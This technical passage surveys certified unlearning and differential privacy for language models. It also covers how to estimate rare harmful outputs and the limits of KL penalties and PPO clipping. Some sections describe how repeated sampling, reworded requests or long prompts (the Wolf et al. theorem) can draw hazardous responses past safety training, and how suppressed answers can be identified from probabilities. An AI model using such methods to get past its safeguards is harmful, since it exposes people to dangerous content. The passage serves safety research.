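The method was designed for models with far fewer parameters than language models have. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that when the number of parameters is large relative to the data, a single Newton step is not enough to delete even one record, because the noise needed to hide the error damages parts of the model that deletion should leave alone. A second step reduces the error enough that far less noise is needed. But each step requires the matrix of second derivatives, which would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters.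 Huang and Canonne show that the number of parameters also limits unlearning in the simpler case of convex losses. The number of records that an algorithm can unlearn without a stored summary and without losing too much accuracy falls with the square root of the number of parameters.

### Private training and groups of documents

Guo and colleagues point out that if the training algorithm is ε-differentially private, the removal guarantee holds even when the removal procedure leaves the model unchanged. However, a removal guarantee does not imply differential privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each new case by looking up the most similar stored example, is not private, but deleting an example from storage removes it completely.

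For k documents the separate factors of e^ε multiply to e^(kε), a property known as group privacy. It also underlies the limit on data poisoning that Ma and colleagues proved. Averaged over training runs, the same factor applies to responses:

e^(−kε) p ≤ r ≤ e^(kε) p.

This limits what deleting documents can achieve, even with complete retraining. If ε = 0.1 and the model gives a hazardous response with average probability 0.2, retraining without ten relevant documents cannot bring r below 0.074. Reaching 10⁻⁶ would require removing at least 123 documents. When private training is strict enough, the model either never learned the hazard from those few documents or learned it from so many others that deleting a few makes little difference.

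The comparison depends heavily on what counts as one document. Google's VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters, trained privately from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The software packs short documents together and splits long ones across several sequences. The training mixture can also include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units.

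If a hazardous document fits in one sequence and appears seven times, group privacy gives ε = 14 for removing all the copies, which allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of 1.2 million. The slack also grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, where k = 7 and ε is the value for a single sequence. For a hazard described on a hundred different web pages, the bound is too loose to be useful. The guarantee for each sequence still holds, but it doesn't cover facts that many sequences share.

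Tests of what VaultGemma learned mostly fit this account. Sinha and colleagues prompted it with 50-token openings from about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably misses the sequences most likely to have been memorised. Ramesh and colleagues asked the model for articles on the AI topics described above, and the checker supported 43.2% of its claims. The figure was 27.7% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could not have read about most of these topics, and 51.9% for a comparable Gemma model trained without privacy. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL. Private training therefore seems to have weakened the model's factual knowledge without preventing it from learning about widely discussed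 topics, though some of its lead over GPT-2 XL may come from general improvements in training methods.

Group privacy limits how much k documents can change the probability of an output, but their actual effect can be far smaller. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, repeating each fact between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none, even though the bound for 60 copies at ε = 13 allows a change by a factor of e^780. A developer therefore can't use the bound to predict how many documents would teach a hazard. That number depends on model size and the amount of noise, and has to be measured.

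### DP2Unlearning

Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, combine private training with a form of retraining that takes little compute. They train a base model under differential privacy and store it permanently. They then fine-tune a copy on the full data without privacy protection, which recovers the accuracy lost to private training, and deploy that copy. When a deletion request arrives, they discard the deployed model and fine-tune a new copy of the stored base on everything except the deleted data. The deleted data can affect the new model only through the private base, so the base's guarantee carries over to the new model.

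They make the base private in two ways. One is DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, which limits how much each example can move the weights and adds noise to every step. The other randomly replaces noun phrases in the training text with similar ones before training.

The experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, with two pretrained models, Phi-1.5B and Llama2-7B. Al Mahmud and colleagues lacked the resources to train a language model from scratch, so fine-tuning on TOFU stood in for original training. To score forgetting, they compared the unlearned model with one trained only on the retained data. They measured how strongly each model preferred false answers to true ones, then tested whether the two sets of scores could have come from the same distribution. They counted a p-value below 0.05 as failure.

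With ε = 1 and 5% of the data deleted, the word-replacement version scored 0.92 on Phi and 0.87 on Llama2. With 10% deleted, the Llama2 score fell to 0.18, which still passed. All four standard unlearning methods tested failed at both deletion percentages. Handling one request on Llama2 took 45 minutes, compared with 96 minutes for retraining. The initial private training added about an hour, but it only had to be done once.

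The certificate explains little of those results. With the DP-SGD version on Phi, scores hardly changed as ε rose from 0.5 to 100. Phi's answers overlapped the correct ones by 0.45 before it saw any TOFU data, 0.42 after private training and 1.00 after ordinary training. The private base had apparently learned almost nothing about the fictional authors, so discarding the later fine-tuning removed nearly everything the model had learned about them. This does achieve forgetting, but a base trained on enough data to be useful might retain much more.

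A bound with ε = 1 also does not cover a whole deletion request. Deleting 5% of TOFU means deleting 200 question-and-answer pairs. If ε = 1 applies to each pair, group privacy gives a factor of e^200 for the whole set, which is no limit in practice. Al Mahmud and colleagues state their guarantee for the whole set without multiplying ε by the number of pairs. Hazardous knowledge learned from hundreds of documents would need a much smaller ε per document, or a definition that treats all those documents as one unit.

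### Why deletion certificates have a lower side

Privacy is a reason to keep q from falling too far below r. Suppose Alice asks a company to delete her records, and a model retrained without them would still produce her street address with probability 10⁻⁴, because the address is a plausible guess. If the unlearning procedure instead pushes the probability to 10⁻¹², an observer can detect the difference by asking for the address 100,000 times. The retrained model would give it about ten times, with only a 0.005% chance of never giving it. If the address never appears, that is strong evidence that somebody suppressed it, and therefore that the company once held it.

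Guo and colleagues wanted their certificate to defeat membership inference, which means working out whether a record was in the training data. Their example of a leak is the leftover weight, where removal did too little, but the lower inequality also rules out removal that does too much.

Experiments show excessive suppression more clearly than they show the leak. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, runs training in reverse on the deleted data. Al Mahmud and colleagues reproduce benchmark figures for Llama2 with 5% of the data deleted. The retrained model assigned the deleted answers an average probability of about 0.10 per token, while the model unlearned by gradient ascent assigned them less than 10⁻²⁴. The unlearned model failed the forgetting test, but gradient ascent also destroyed its performance on everything else, so the failure may reflect general damage.

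Hsu and colleagues' image experiments are a little more informative. After gradient ascent, the classifier misclassified 61% of the deleted images, compared with 9.5% for the retrained one, but classified 95% of the retained images correctly. An attack that used the classifier's output probabilities to guess whether an image had been in the training data never failed on the deleted images, whereas it failed 22.5% of the time against the retrained classifier. Making the model worse at recognising the images did not hide that it had trained on them, although the experiment does not separate the effect of suppression from other traces. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless regard falling below the retrained model as "more tolerable" than staying above it, and their method pushes recognition of altered deleted images down with no lower limit.

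The privacy argument mostly doesn't apply to hazardous knowledge. Alice has an interest in nobody learning that the company held her records, but information about making a nerve agent usually involves no such person. If the developer has announced that it removed the chemistry, an observer who concludes from the model's silence that a synthesis route was suppressed learns nothing new and still doesn't have the route. There are exceptions, such as hospital records that contain both patients' details and dangerous laboratory methods. In those cases the lower limit protects the patients and could apply to their details alone.

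There is a safety argument for a lower limit in one narrow case. Suppose an attacker knows that a missing reagent is one of four and can read the model's probabilities. A model that never learned the answer might give each about 0.25. If unlearning has pushed the correct one to 10⁻⁹ and left the others near 0.33, the attacker can identify it by picking the least likely. Keeping the correct reagent's probability close to r would prevent this. The attack works only when the attacker already has a short list of candidates. There is no such list for a full synthesis procedure, and a probability of 10⁻¹² does not help anyone write it.

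Even in the reagent case, the useful comparison is with a model that never learned the answer. If the original model gave the correct reagent a probability of 0.9, a two-sided bound relative to that model with ε = 0.1 would keep the probability at 0.89 or higher, and an attacker would find the reagent by picking the most likely answer.

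## How far a hazardous probability has to fall

Under a certificate that compares the updated model with the original, a hazardous response remains at least e^(−ε) times as likely as before. Whether that probability is low enough depends on how many responses people draw from the model and how much harm one hazardous response can do.

### The chance of at least one hazardous response

If a model gives a hazardous response to a prompt with probability q, the chance that n independent responses are all harmless is (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one hazardous response is therefore

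1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each response is hazardous with probability q, the chance of getting at least one hazardous response in n independent responses reaches one half at n = ln 2 / [−ln(1 − q)], or about 0.69/q when q is small. With a probability of p = 10⁻³ before the update, this takes about 690 responses. An update with ε = 1 can lower the probability to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ at best, which raises the number to about 1,880. A script that collects one response a second would need 31 minutes instead of 12.

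| ε | Lowest q from p = 10⁻³ | Responses for an even chance | Chance of at least one in 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 690 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 770 | 60% |
| 1 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,880 | 31% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,900 | 9.5% |
| 6.9 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 690,000 | 0.1% |
| 13.8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 680 million | 0.0001% |

The same formula gives the suppression a developer needs. Suppose users will request the hazardous output N times over the model's lifetime, and the developer will accept a probability t that at least one request succeeds. Then q can be at most about t/N, and a two-sided bound must have ε ≥ ln(pN/t). For p = 10⁻³, N = 10⁶ and t = 0.01, q can be at most about 10⁻⁸, and ε must be at least 11.5.

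Large deployments make such values of N realistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. That produces one harmful response a day on average, and a 63% chance of at least one on any day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which are too small to measure by simply sampling responses but large enough to matter at this scale.

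### Why a single refusal is weak evidence

Many safety tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The model then gives the same response every time, so the test finds a hazard probability of either 0 or 1 and can't distinguish a q of 10⁻² from a q of 10⁻⁹.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested unlearned models by sampling instead. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k responses. If each response either leaks the information or doesn't, this is 1 − (1 − q)^k, averaged over the test questions. They estimated it by drawing more than k responses and calculating the share of all possible groups of k that include at least one leak. On three benchmarks, leakage rose sharply with k for almost all the existing unlearning methods.

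One of their examples is a news story about a Polish bus route numbered 666, which the operator renumbered 669. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant text under greedy decoding, but each produced the correct number at least once in 64 samples. A model retrained without the story did too, perhaps because 669 is an easy guess. An unlearned model can therefore leak an answer under repeated sampling even if it perfectly matches a retrained model.

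Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a method that repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing responses to the material to be forgotten. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, the method left almost no leaks in 128 samples per question. But for any single question, 128 clean samples only show with 95% confidence that q is below 2.3%.

That figure comes from the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on a probability given a count of successes. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed using it to evaluate unlearning. When none of n responses leaks, the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Showing that q is below 10⁻⁹ this way would take three billion clean responses to one prompt.

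### Harmful responses in 10,000 samples

Angell and colleagues sampled enough responses to observe moderately rare ones. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used no jailbreaks. Five models with safety training each answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with ordinary sampling at temperature 1. A language model trained as a judge scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

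| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If an update cut each of these probabilities by a factor of e, 10,000 samples from the updated model would carry about the same risk as 3,700 from the original.

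Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in each set of 10,000. The Olmo result suggests a lower error rate, since one false alarm in 50,000 would produce the whole 17.9%. The judge could still make more mistakes on models that write differently. All five models are small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about the largest systems.

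### Estimating small probabilities

Sampling 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, and it reveals little about probabilities much below 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, U, and correct for the difference. If Q is the model under test and h(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k responses is

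q ≈ (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) × Q(yᵢ)/U(yᵢ), with each yᵢ drawn from U.

Suppose Q gives harmful responses once in a million attempts and U gives them half the time. Harmful responses from U then have an average weight of two in a million. The other half of U's responses are harmless and count as zero, so the overall average is one in a million. The method can measure this average from a modest number of samples because harmful responses are common under U.

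To build U, Angell and colleagues record the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs. If the steered model differs too much from Q, the weights vary widely. They limit this by mixing the steered model's token probabilities with Q's and by switching back to Q after a set number of tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

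With 1,000 samples, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful response, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, which could be too low if U rarely produces the kind of harmful response that Q would give.

The method also showed that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the original wording to 1.4 × 10⁻³ for the most harmful rewrite. For Phi-4, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. A probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² is far too small to check directly, but ordinary sampling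 confirmed that the riskiest rewrites produced harmful responses sooner.

A developer must therefore start from the riskiest wording that users are likely to try. Lowering Phi-4's probability from 1.5 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ would require ε = 14.2, even though its probability under the original wording was already well below that target.

### Lower and upper bounds

Importance sampling gives an estimate with no guarantee that the true value is above or below it. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, given a rule for deciding which responses are harmful. They treat the possible responses to a prompt as a tree whose branches are next tokens with known probabilities. Once the text on a path is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so they add the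 probability of reaching that point to a running total and stop exploring that path. The total is a lower bound because any harmful paths they miss could only add to it.

The tree is far too large to explore completely, so the search favours likely paths on which the model's activations resemble those for harmful text. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the total may be too small to be useful, but it is still a valid lower bound.

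In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked about the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of about 1,000 tokens and sampling at temperature 1 from the ten most likely tokens. The lower bound on the probability of a harmful response was 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. The upper bound, a Clopper–Pearson limit with 95% confidence, was 5.2%, about what 70 responses, all harmless, would give. The bounds differ by a factor of 120,000, so this test couldn't detect a cut in the probability by a factor of e. It also doesn't measure the chance of usable instructions, because a response counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals.

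A developer can still combine a lower bound on the original model's probability, p, with a two-sided certificate to get a lower bound on the updated model's probability, q, without testing the updated model. If p is at least 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ and the certified ε is 1, then q is at least 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ under the same sampling settings.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, explore a much smaller tree but cover all of it. They keep at most the two most likely tokens at each step and stop after eight tokens, giving at most 256 openings. A judge labels each opening, and they add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The sum is exact for this tree, and they class all the discarded probability as unknown.

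Four models gave no harmful responses to 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding, but the harmful probability within the tree was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. With ε = 1, a hazard with probability 0.211 could fall no lower than 0.078, and nine responses would still have a better-than-even chance of including it.

Eight tokens are only a few words, so the judge has to guess where a response is heading. Kapoor and colleagues checked the results against 100 full responses for each of 540 prompts per model, using a different judge. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. The method is therefore useful for finding prompts on which a refusal is fragile, but unsuitable for confirming deep suppression, because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁹ usually has an early token that the tree leaves out.

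### Making a rare behaviour likely with a long prompt

The repeated-sampling calculation assumes that the user keeps sending the same prompt. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a user can instead find a prompt that makes a rare behaviour common. Its framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores each sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good) and describes a model by its expected score.

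The theorem makes three assumptions.

- The model's distribution over text, before any prompt, is a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight α > 0 and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α.
- The ill-behaved component's expected score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt.
- When the text so far comes from the ill-behaved component, its next sentence adds on average more than a fixed amount β to the log odds that the text came from that component.

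Then, for any small margin η, some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below γ + η. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 4].

The proof works like Bayesian updating. The odds of the ill-behaved component start at α to 1 − α. Each sentence typical of that component multiplies the odds by about e^β, so a small α only slightly delays the shift toward it.

If a two-sided bound covers whole texts, prompts included, its lower half keeps the weight of the ill-behaved component at or above e^(−ε) α, so the theorem can still apply. The required prompt grows by at most ε/β sentences, provided that the rest of the updated model is still as easy to distinguish from that component. Wolf and colleagues estimate that β is between 5 and 20 for Llama models. Even an ε of 13.8, which permits a million-fold cut, would then add fewer than three sentences.

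If the certificate instead covers the responses to each prompt separately, the theorem isn't needed. At ε = 1, the complement floor already means that a prompt that almost always works on the original model also almost always works on the updated one.

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues requires more than a finite probability of the behaviour, although their summary mentions only that condition. Suppose a model picks a nine-digit code at random whenever anyone asks for a password. It gives the right code with probability 10⁻⁹, but no prompt that omits the code will make that answer likely, because no component of the model consistently produces it. The same may be true of a hazardous fact after thorough unlearning. A prompt can make the model more willing to answer, but it can't supply the missing fact unless the user already knows it.

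Nobody has shown that real models divide neatly into such components. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot extract them, and used a model fine-tuned towards bad behaviour as a substitute. With it they wrote prompts that turned Llama 2 13B's chat model towards that behaviour after about three sentences, close to the length their theory predicted. They tested disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are attitudes rather than technical knowledge. They also scored single sentences, whereas a synthesis route takes many. The theorem doesn't apply to filters outside the model, but it does cover the related safeguard of sampling n responses and keeping the best-behaved one, which lengthens the required prompt by only (ln n)/β.

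### Which hazards a modest cut helps with

A modest cut in probability is worthwhile when each hazardous response does its own limited damage and nobody is trying to obtain one. Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong medicine dose in one of every 100,000 conversations. Over ten million conversations, an update certified at ε = 1 could reduce the expected number of errors from 100 to about 37, but no lower.

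The benefit can be larger when an accident requires several rare failures in a row. If a program causes damage only when ten independent responses in a single run are all faulty, dividing the probability of each fault by e divides the chance of damage by e^10, or about 22,000.

Deliberate users can usually retry each step until it works, so unlearning hinders them far less. If each of ten steps succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the whole task takes about 10,000 responses on average, and ε = 1 raises this to at most about 27,000.

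A modest cut in probability is more useful when the number of attempts is limited. If each attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻³, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 9.5% chance of getting the answer. At 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, the chance falls to 3.6%. But if 1,000 people each make 100 attempts, about 36 of them succeed, and any one of them can publish the answer.

For information that someone needs to obtain only once, such as a nerve-agent synthesis, a cut of this size is therefore close to useless, because the user can save the text. The main remaining obstacle is recognising the right answer. This is easy when every other response is a refusal, or when the user can test answers automatically, as with attack software. A correct synthesis route among hundreds of plausible but wrong ones is much harder to identify without expertise or laboratory work. A two-sided bound makes it hard to hide the correct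 route in this way, since at ε = 1 each wrong route can become at most 2.7 times as likely as in the original model.

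## Training rules that bound the ratio in both directions

Developers rarely certify a two-sided bound for an update, but one common training objective, which rewards good responses and penalises distance from the original model, implies such a bound if training reaches its optimum. Many training algorithms clip the ratio, which resembles a two-sided bound but doesn't enforce one. The usual unlearning objectives set no lower limit on the ratio.

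### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model to produce responses that score well on a reward learned from people's preferences. Let v(y) be the reward for response y. Training looks for the distribution Q that maximises

(average of v(y) under Q) − β KL(Q‖P).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[Q(y)/P(y)] over responses drawn from Q, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the well-known solution:

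Q*(y) = P(y) e^(v(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ P(y) e^(v(y)/β).

Solving this equation for P(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(Q‖Q*). The first term does not depend on Q. The second is never positive and is zero only when Q = Q*, so Q* is the only maximizer.

The log ratio of the optimised model to the original is therefore v(y)/β − ln Z. Since Z is an average of e^(v/β), ln Z lies between the lowest and highest values of v/β. If the rewards span a range R, every log ratio is within R/β of zero, so Q* satisfies a two-sided bound with ε = R/β. With R = 1 and β = 1, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

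The largest log ratio minus the smallest is exactly R/β, so the more some responses rise, the less others can fall. Suppose hazardous responses earn 0, all others earn 1, and β = 0.1. If hazardous responses have a total probability of 10⁻³ before training, they fall to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is almost exactly the suppression floor because the other responses hardly rise. If they start at 0.99, they fall only to 0.0045, because the harmless responses become about 100 times as likely and the log of that increase is nearly half of R/β.

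The developer can lower the floor by reducing β or widening the reward range. Cutting a hazard's probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ with rewards between 0 and 1 requires β to be about 0.07. The larger ε also lets probabilities rise by the same factor, which could happen if the reward model favoured an unnoticed hazard.

The bound can also differ between prompts. Matrenok and colleagues study training that rewards a model for succeeding at least once in k attempts. When each attempt either succeeds or fails, the solution has the same form, with β replaced by β / [k(1 − s)^(k−1)], where s is the optimised model's success rate on the prompt. They intend this for mathematics and programming, where it directs training towards hard problems. It would be a poor choice for suppressing rare hazards. If "success" means a harmless response and the model already succeeds 99.9% of the time, then k = 4 and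 β = 0.1 give an ε of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 10 for ordinary training, so harmful responses would keep almost all of their probability.

Some decoding rules use the same exponential weighting. They multiply each possible next token's probability by e^(λV), where V is the estimated chance that the finished response will be safe, and then rescale. Because V is between 0 and 1, every token's log ratio stays within λ of zero. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, instead propose giving zero probability to every token with V below a threshold. They aim to leave more safe responses unchanged and to reduce sensitivity to errors in V, but this also removes the lower bound.

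### The exponential mechanism and its different comparison

The formula for Q* closely resembles the exponential mechanism, a standard method in differential privacy. That mechanism chooses an output with probability proportional to e^(εu/2Δ), where u is the output's usefulness according to the data and Δ is the most that one person's record can change u. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, point out that the KL-penalised optimum differs from the exponential mechanism only by the extra factor P(y). They use this to show that a response sampled from the optimised model can be differentially private without added noise.

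Their guarantee compares two models optimised on neighbouring datasets. If one person's preferences can change any reward by at most Δ, the log ratio between the two models is at most 2Δ/β, half from the reward and half from Z. With Δ = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is 0.02. The bound on the log ratio to the original model depends on the full reward range and is still 10. A developer could truthfully report ε = 0.02 for an update that makes a hazardous response 22,000 times rarer, because the update would have been nearly the same without any one person's data.

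Both calculations assume that training finds the optimum. Matrenok and colleagues distinguish algorithms that approximate the gradient of the objective, such as PPO, from those that fit the model directly to Q*, such as DPO (direct preference optimisation). Neither approach guarantees that a neural network reaches Q* on every prompt.

A trained model can violate the bound by a large factor and still score very close to the objective's maximum. Its score falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(Q‖Q*). Suppose β = 0.1 and training gives a response probability 10⁻⁴ when its probability under Q* is 10⁻⁹, with all other probabilities scaled in proportion. The response is 100,000 times too likely, but the objective is only about 0.0001 below its maximum. Removing a rare response completely would lower the objective even less. The value of R/β therefore describes the optimum Q*, and certifying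 the trained model would require a separate check of its probabilities.

### Clipping in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits changes by a different method. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for tasks such as simulated robotics and Atari games, and developers later adopted it for language models.

1. The current model generates a batch of responses, and a reward model or automatic checker scores them.
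2. The trainer gives each token an advantage A, an estimate of how much better the result was than expected.
3. The trainer takes several gradient steps, which tend to raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower the others.
4. The updated model generates the next batch and becomes the new reference.

If ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it, the contribution of that token to the objective is

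min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A],

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Schulman and colleagues suggest c = 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token with a negative advantage falls below 0.8 times its starting probability, reducing it further no longer improves its term in the objective. The same happens above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage.

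Clipping removes an incentive to move the ratio further but doesn't stop it from moving. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that clipping is not a safety guarantee. All tokens share the model's weights, so a gradient step meant for one token can push another further outside the range. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) prove that this happens whenever the overall gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient that would push the clipped ratio outwards. This condition held in 25% to 45% of their samples, depending on the task. On almost all their benchmark tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, despite an upper limit of 1.2.

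Wang and colleagues also prove that an unsampled action's probability can fall to zero while the sampled action stays within its limits. For example, if the sampled token's probability stays at 0.90, an update can still move all of another token's 0.01 probability to a third token. A hazardous response with probability 10⁻⁶ will usually be absent from the batch, so clipping usually doesn't directly limit how much its probability rises or falls.

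Even if every ratio obeyed the limits, they would only restrict how much each token's probability could change in one round. A token that fell to 0.8 times its previous probability in each round would be about a thousand times less likely after 31 rounds. The same drop in 31 of a response's tokens could make the whole response a thousand times less likely in a single round. If every token in a 200-token response fell that much, the response could become about 10¹⁹ times less likely in one round.

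### Different limits for rises and falls

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, presents an open-source system for training models to reason. It sets the lower and upper limits on the ratio separately, at 0.8 and 1.28. The upper limit is looser because a fixed ratio restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, whereas one at 0.9 can rise to 1. In early experiments, the responses had become nearly identical, and raising the upper limit made them more varied.

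The lower limit stays at 0.8 because a looser one would drive these tokens' probabilities to zero and collapse the range of responses. In reasoning training, a rare token may begin a useful line of thought that the model has not yet learned to exploit. A developer unlearning a hazard wants this collapse, but only for hazardous responses. The clipping rule treats hazardous responses differently from others only through the advantages.

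The system takes 16 gradient steps per round, so 31 rounds would be 496 steps. It omits the KL penalty, on the grounds that a reasoning model may need to move far from its starting point. Without that penalty, R/β no longer limits the total change, and each round resets the clipping limits around the latest model.

*DCPO* (2025) instead relaxes the lower limit to 0.5 for sufficiently rare tokens, to give the model more room to explore. At that limit, cutting a token's probability a thousandfold takes ten rounds. Neither choice comes from an analysis of how rare a dangerous response should be.

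Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that ratios are the wrong quantity to limit when training language models. A token that rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ has a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, although very little probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and is not clipped, although the combined probability of all other tokens rises twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.20. A two-sided bound would need ε = 3.0 to allow that rise, but clipping does not detect it because it uses only the sampled token's ratio.

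Qi and colleagues' alternative limits an estimate of how much the whole next-token distribution has changed, such as total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. They report more stable training and better results on competition mathematics. Like any limit on differences in probability, this gives little protection against rare hazards. For example, a limit of 0.01 would let any token probability below 0.01 fall to zero. This may be the right trade-off for stable training, since large shifts in probability cause the instability.

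Developers often use one program to generate responses and another to train the model, and Qi and colleagues also found that the two can compute different probabilities from identical weights. The resulting ratios vary most for rare tokens. A ratio certificate would therefore need to specify the software that calculates the probabilities and allow for its numerical error.

### Unlearning objectives without a lower limit

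Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning objective, lowers ln Q(y) for each response y in the material to be forgotten. The logarithm has no lower bound, so the objective keeps improving as Q(y) approaches zero. Developers usually stop training after a set number of steps or add a second objective that preserves performance on other material.

In the Llama2 figures that Al Mahmud and colleagues reproduced, gradient ascent made the deleted answers at least 10²³ times less likely per token than retraining did, but it also ruined the rest of the model. If a strict limit kept each round from lowering a probability below 0.8 times its previous value, a fall of that size would take about 240 rounds.

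Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the descent. It adapts DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, by keeping only the rejected ones. For each response to be forgotten, it minimises

(2/β) ln[1 + (Q(y)/P(y))^β].

This loss approaches zero as Q(y) does, so it sets no lower limit on the ratio either. Its advantage over gradient ascent is that the push on ln Q(y) weakens as the response becomes rarer. Differentiating the loss with β = 0.1 shows that the push is still 67% of its initial strength after a thousandfold cut in Q(y) and 22% after a billionfold cut. The original model P appears in the formula only to control how fast Q(y) falls.

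A lower limit can instead apply to safe responses. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) aim to preserve a model's safe behaviour during fine-tuning on new data. They require the log-probability of the desired safe response to fall by at most 0.1 from its original value on at least 95% of a set of safety examples. Those responses must therefore keep at least 90% of their original probability, while the probability of hazardous responses can fall without limit. The requirement covers only the examples in the set, and even for those, the guarantee assumes exact gradients, whereas training estimates them from small batches.

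### Support-preserving alignment

Some work derives a limit on safety training from a much weaker condition than a two-sided bound. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call an update support-preserving if every response that was possible before it remains possible afterwards:

P(y) > 0 implies Q(y) > 0.

Any two-sided bound with a finite ε preserves support, but the reverse isn't true. An update that cuts a hazard from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is support-preserving, even though nobody would ever see the response. Language models normally give every token a positive probability because they compute probabilities with a softmax function. Almost any training, including gradient ascent, therefore preserves support unless the decoding rule excludes unlikely tokens. The first theorem of Dutt and colleagues, that harmful probability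 stays above zero under a support-preserving update, is correct but doesn't limit how small that probability can be.

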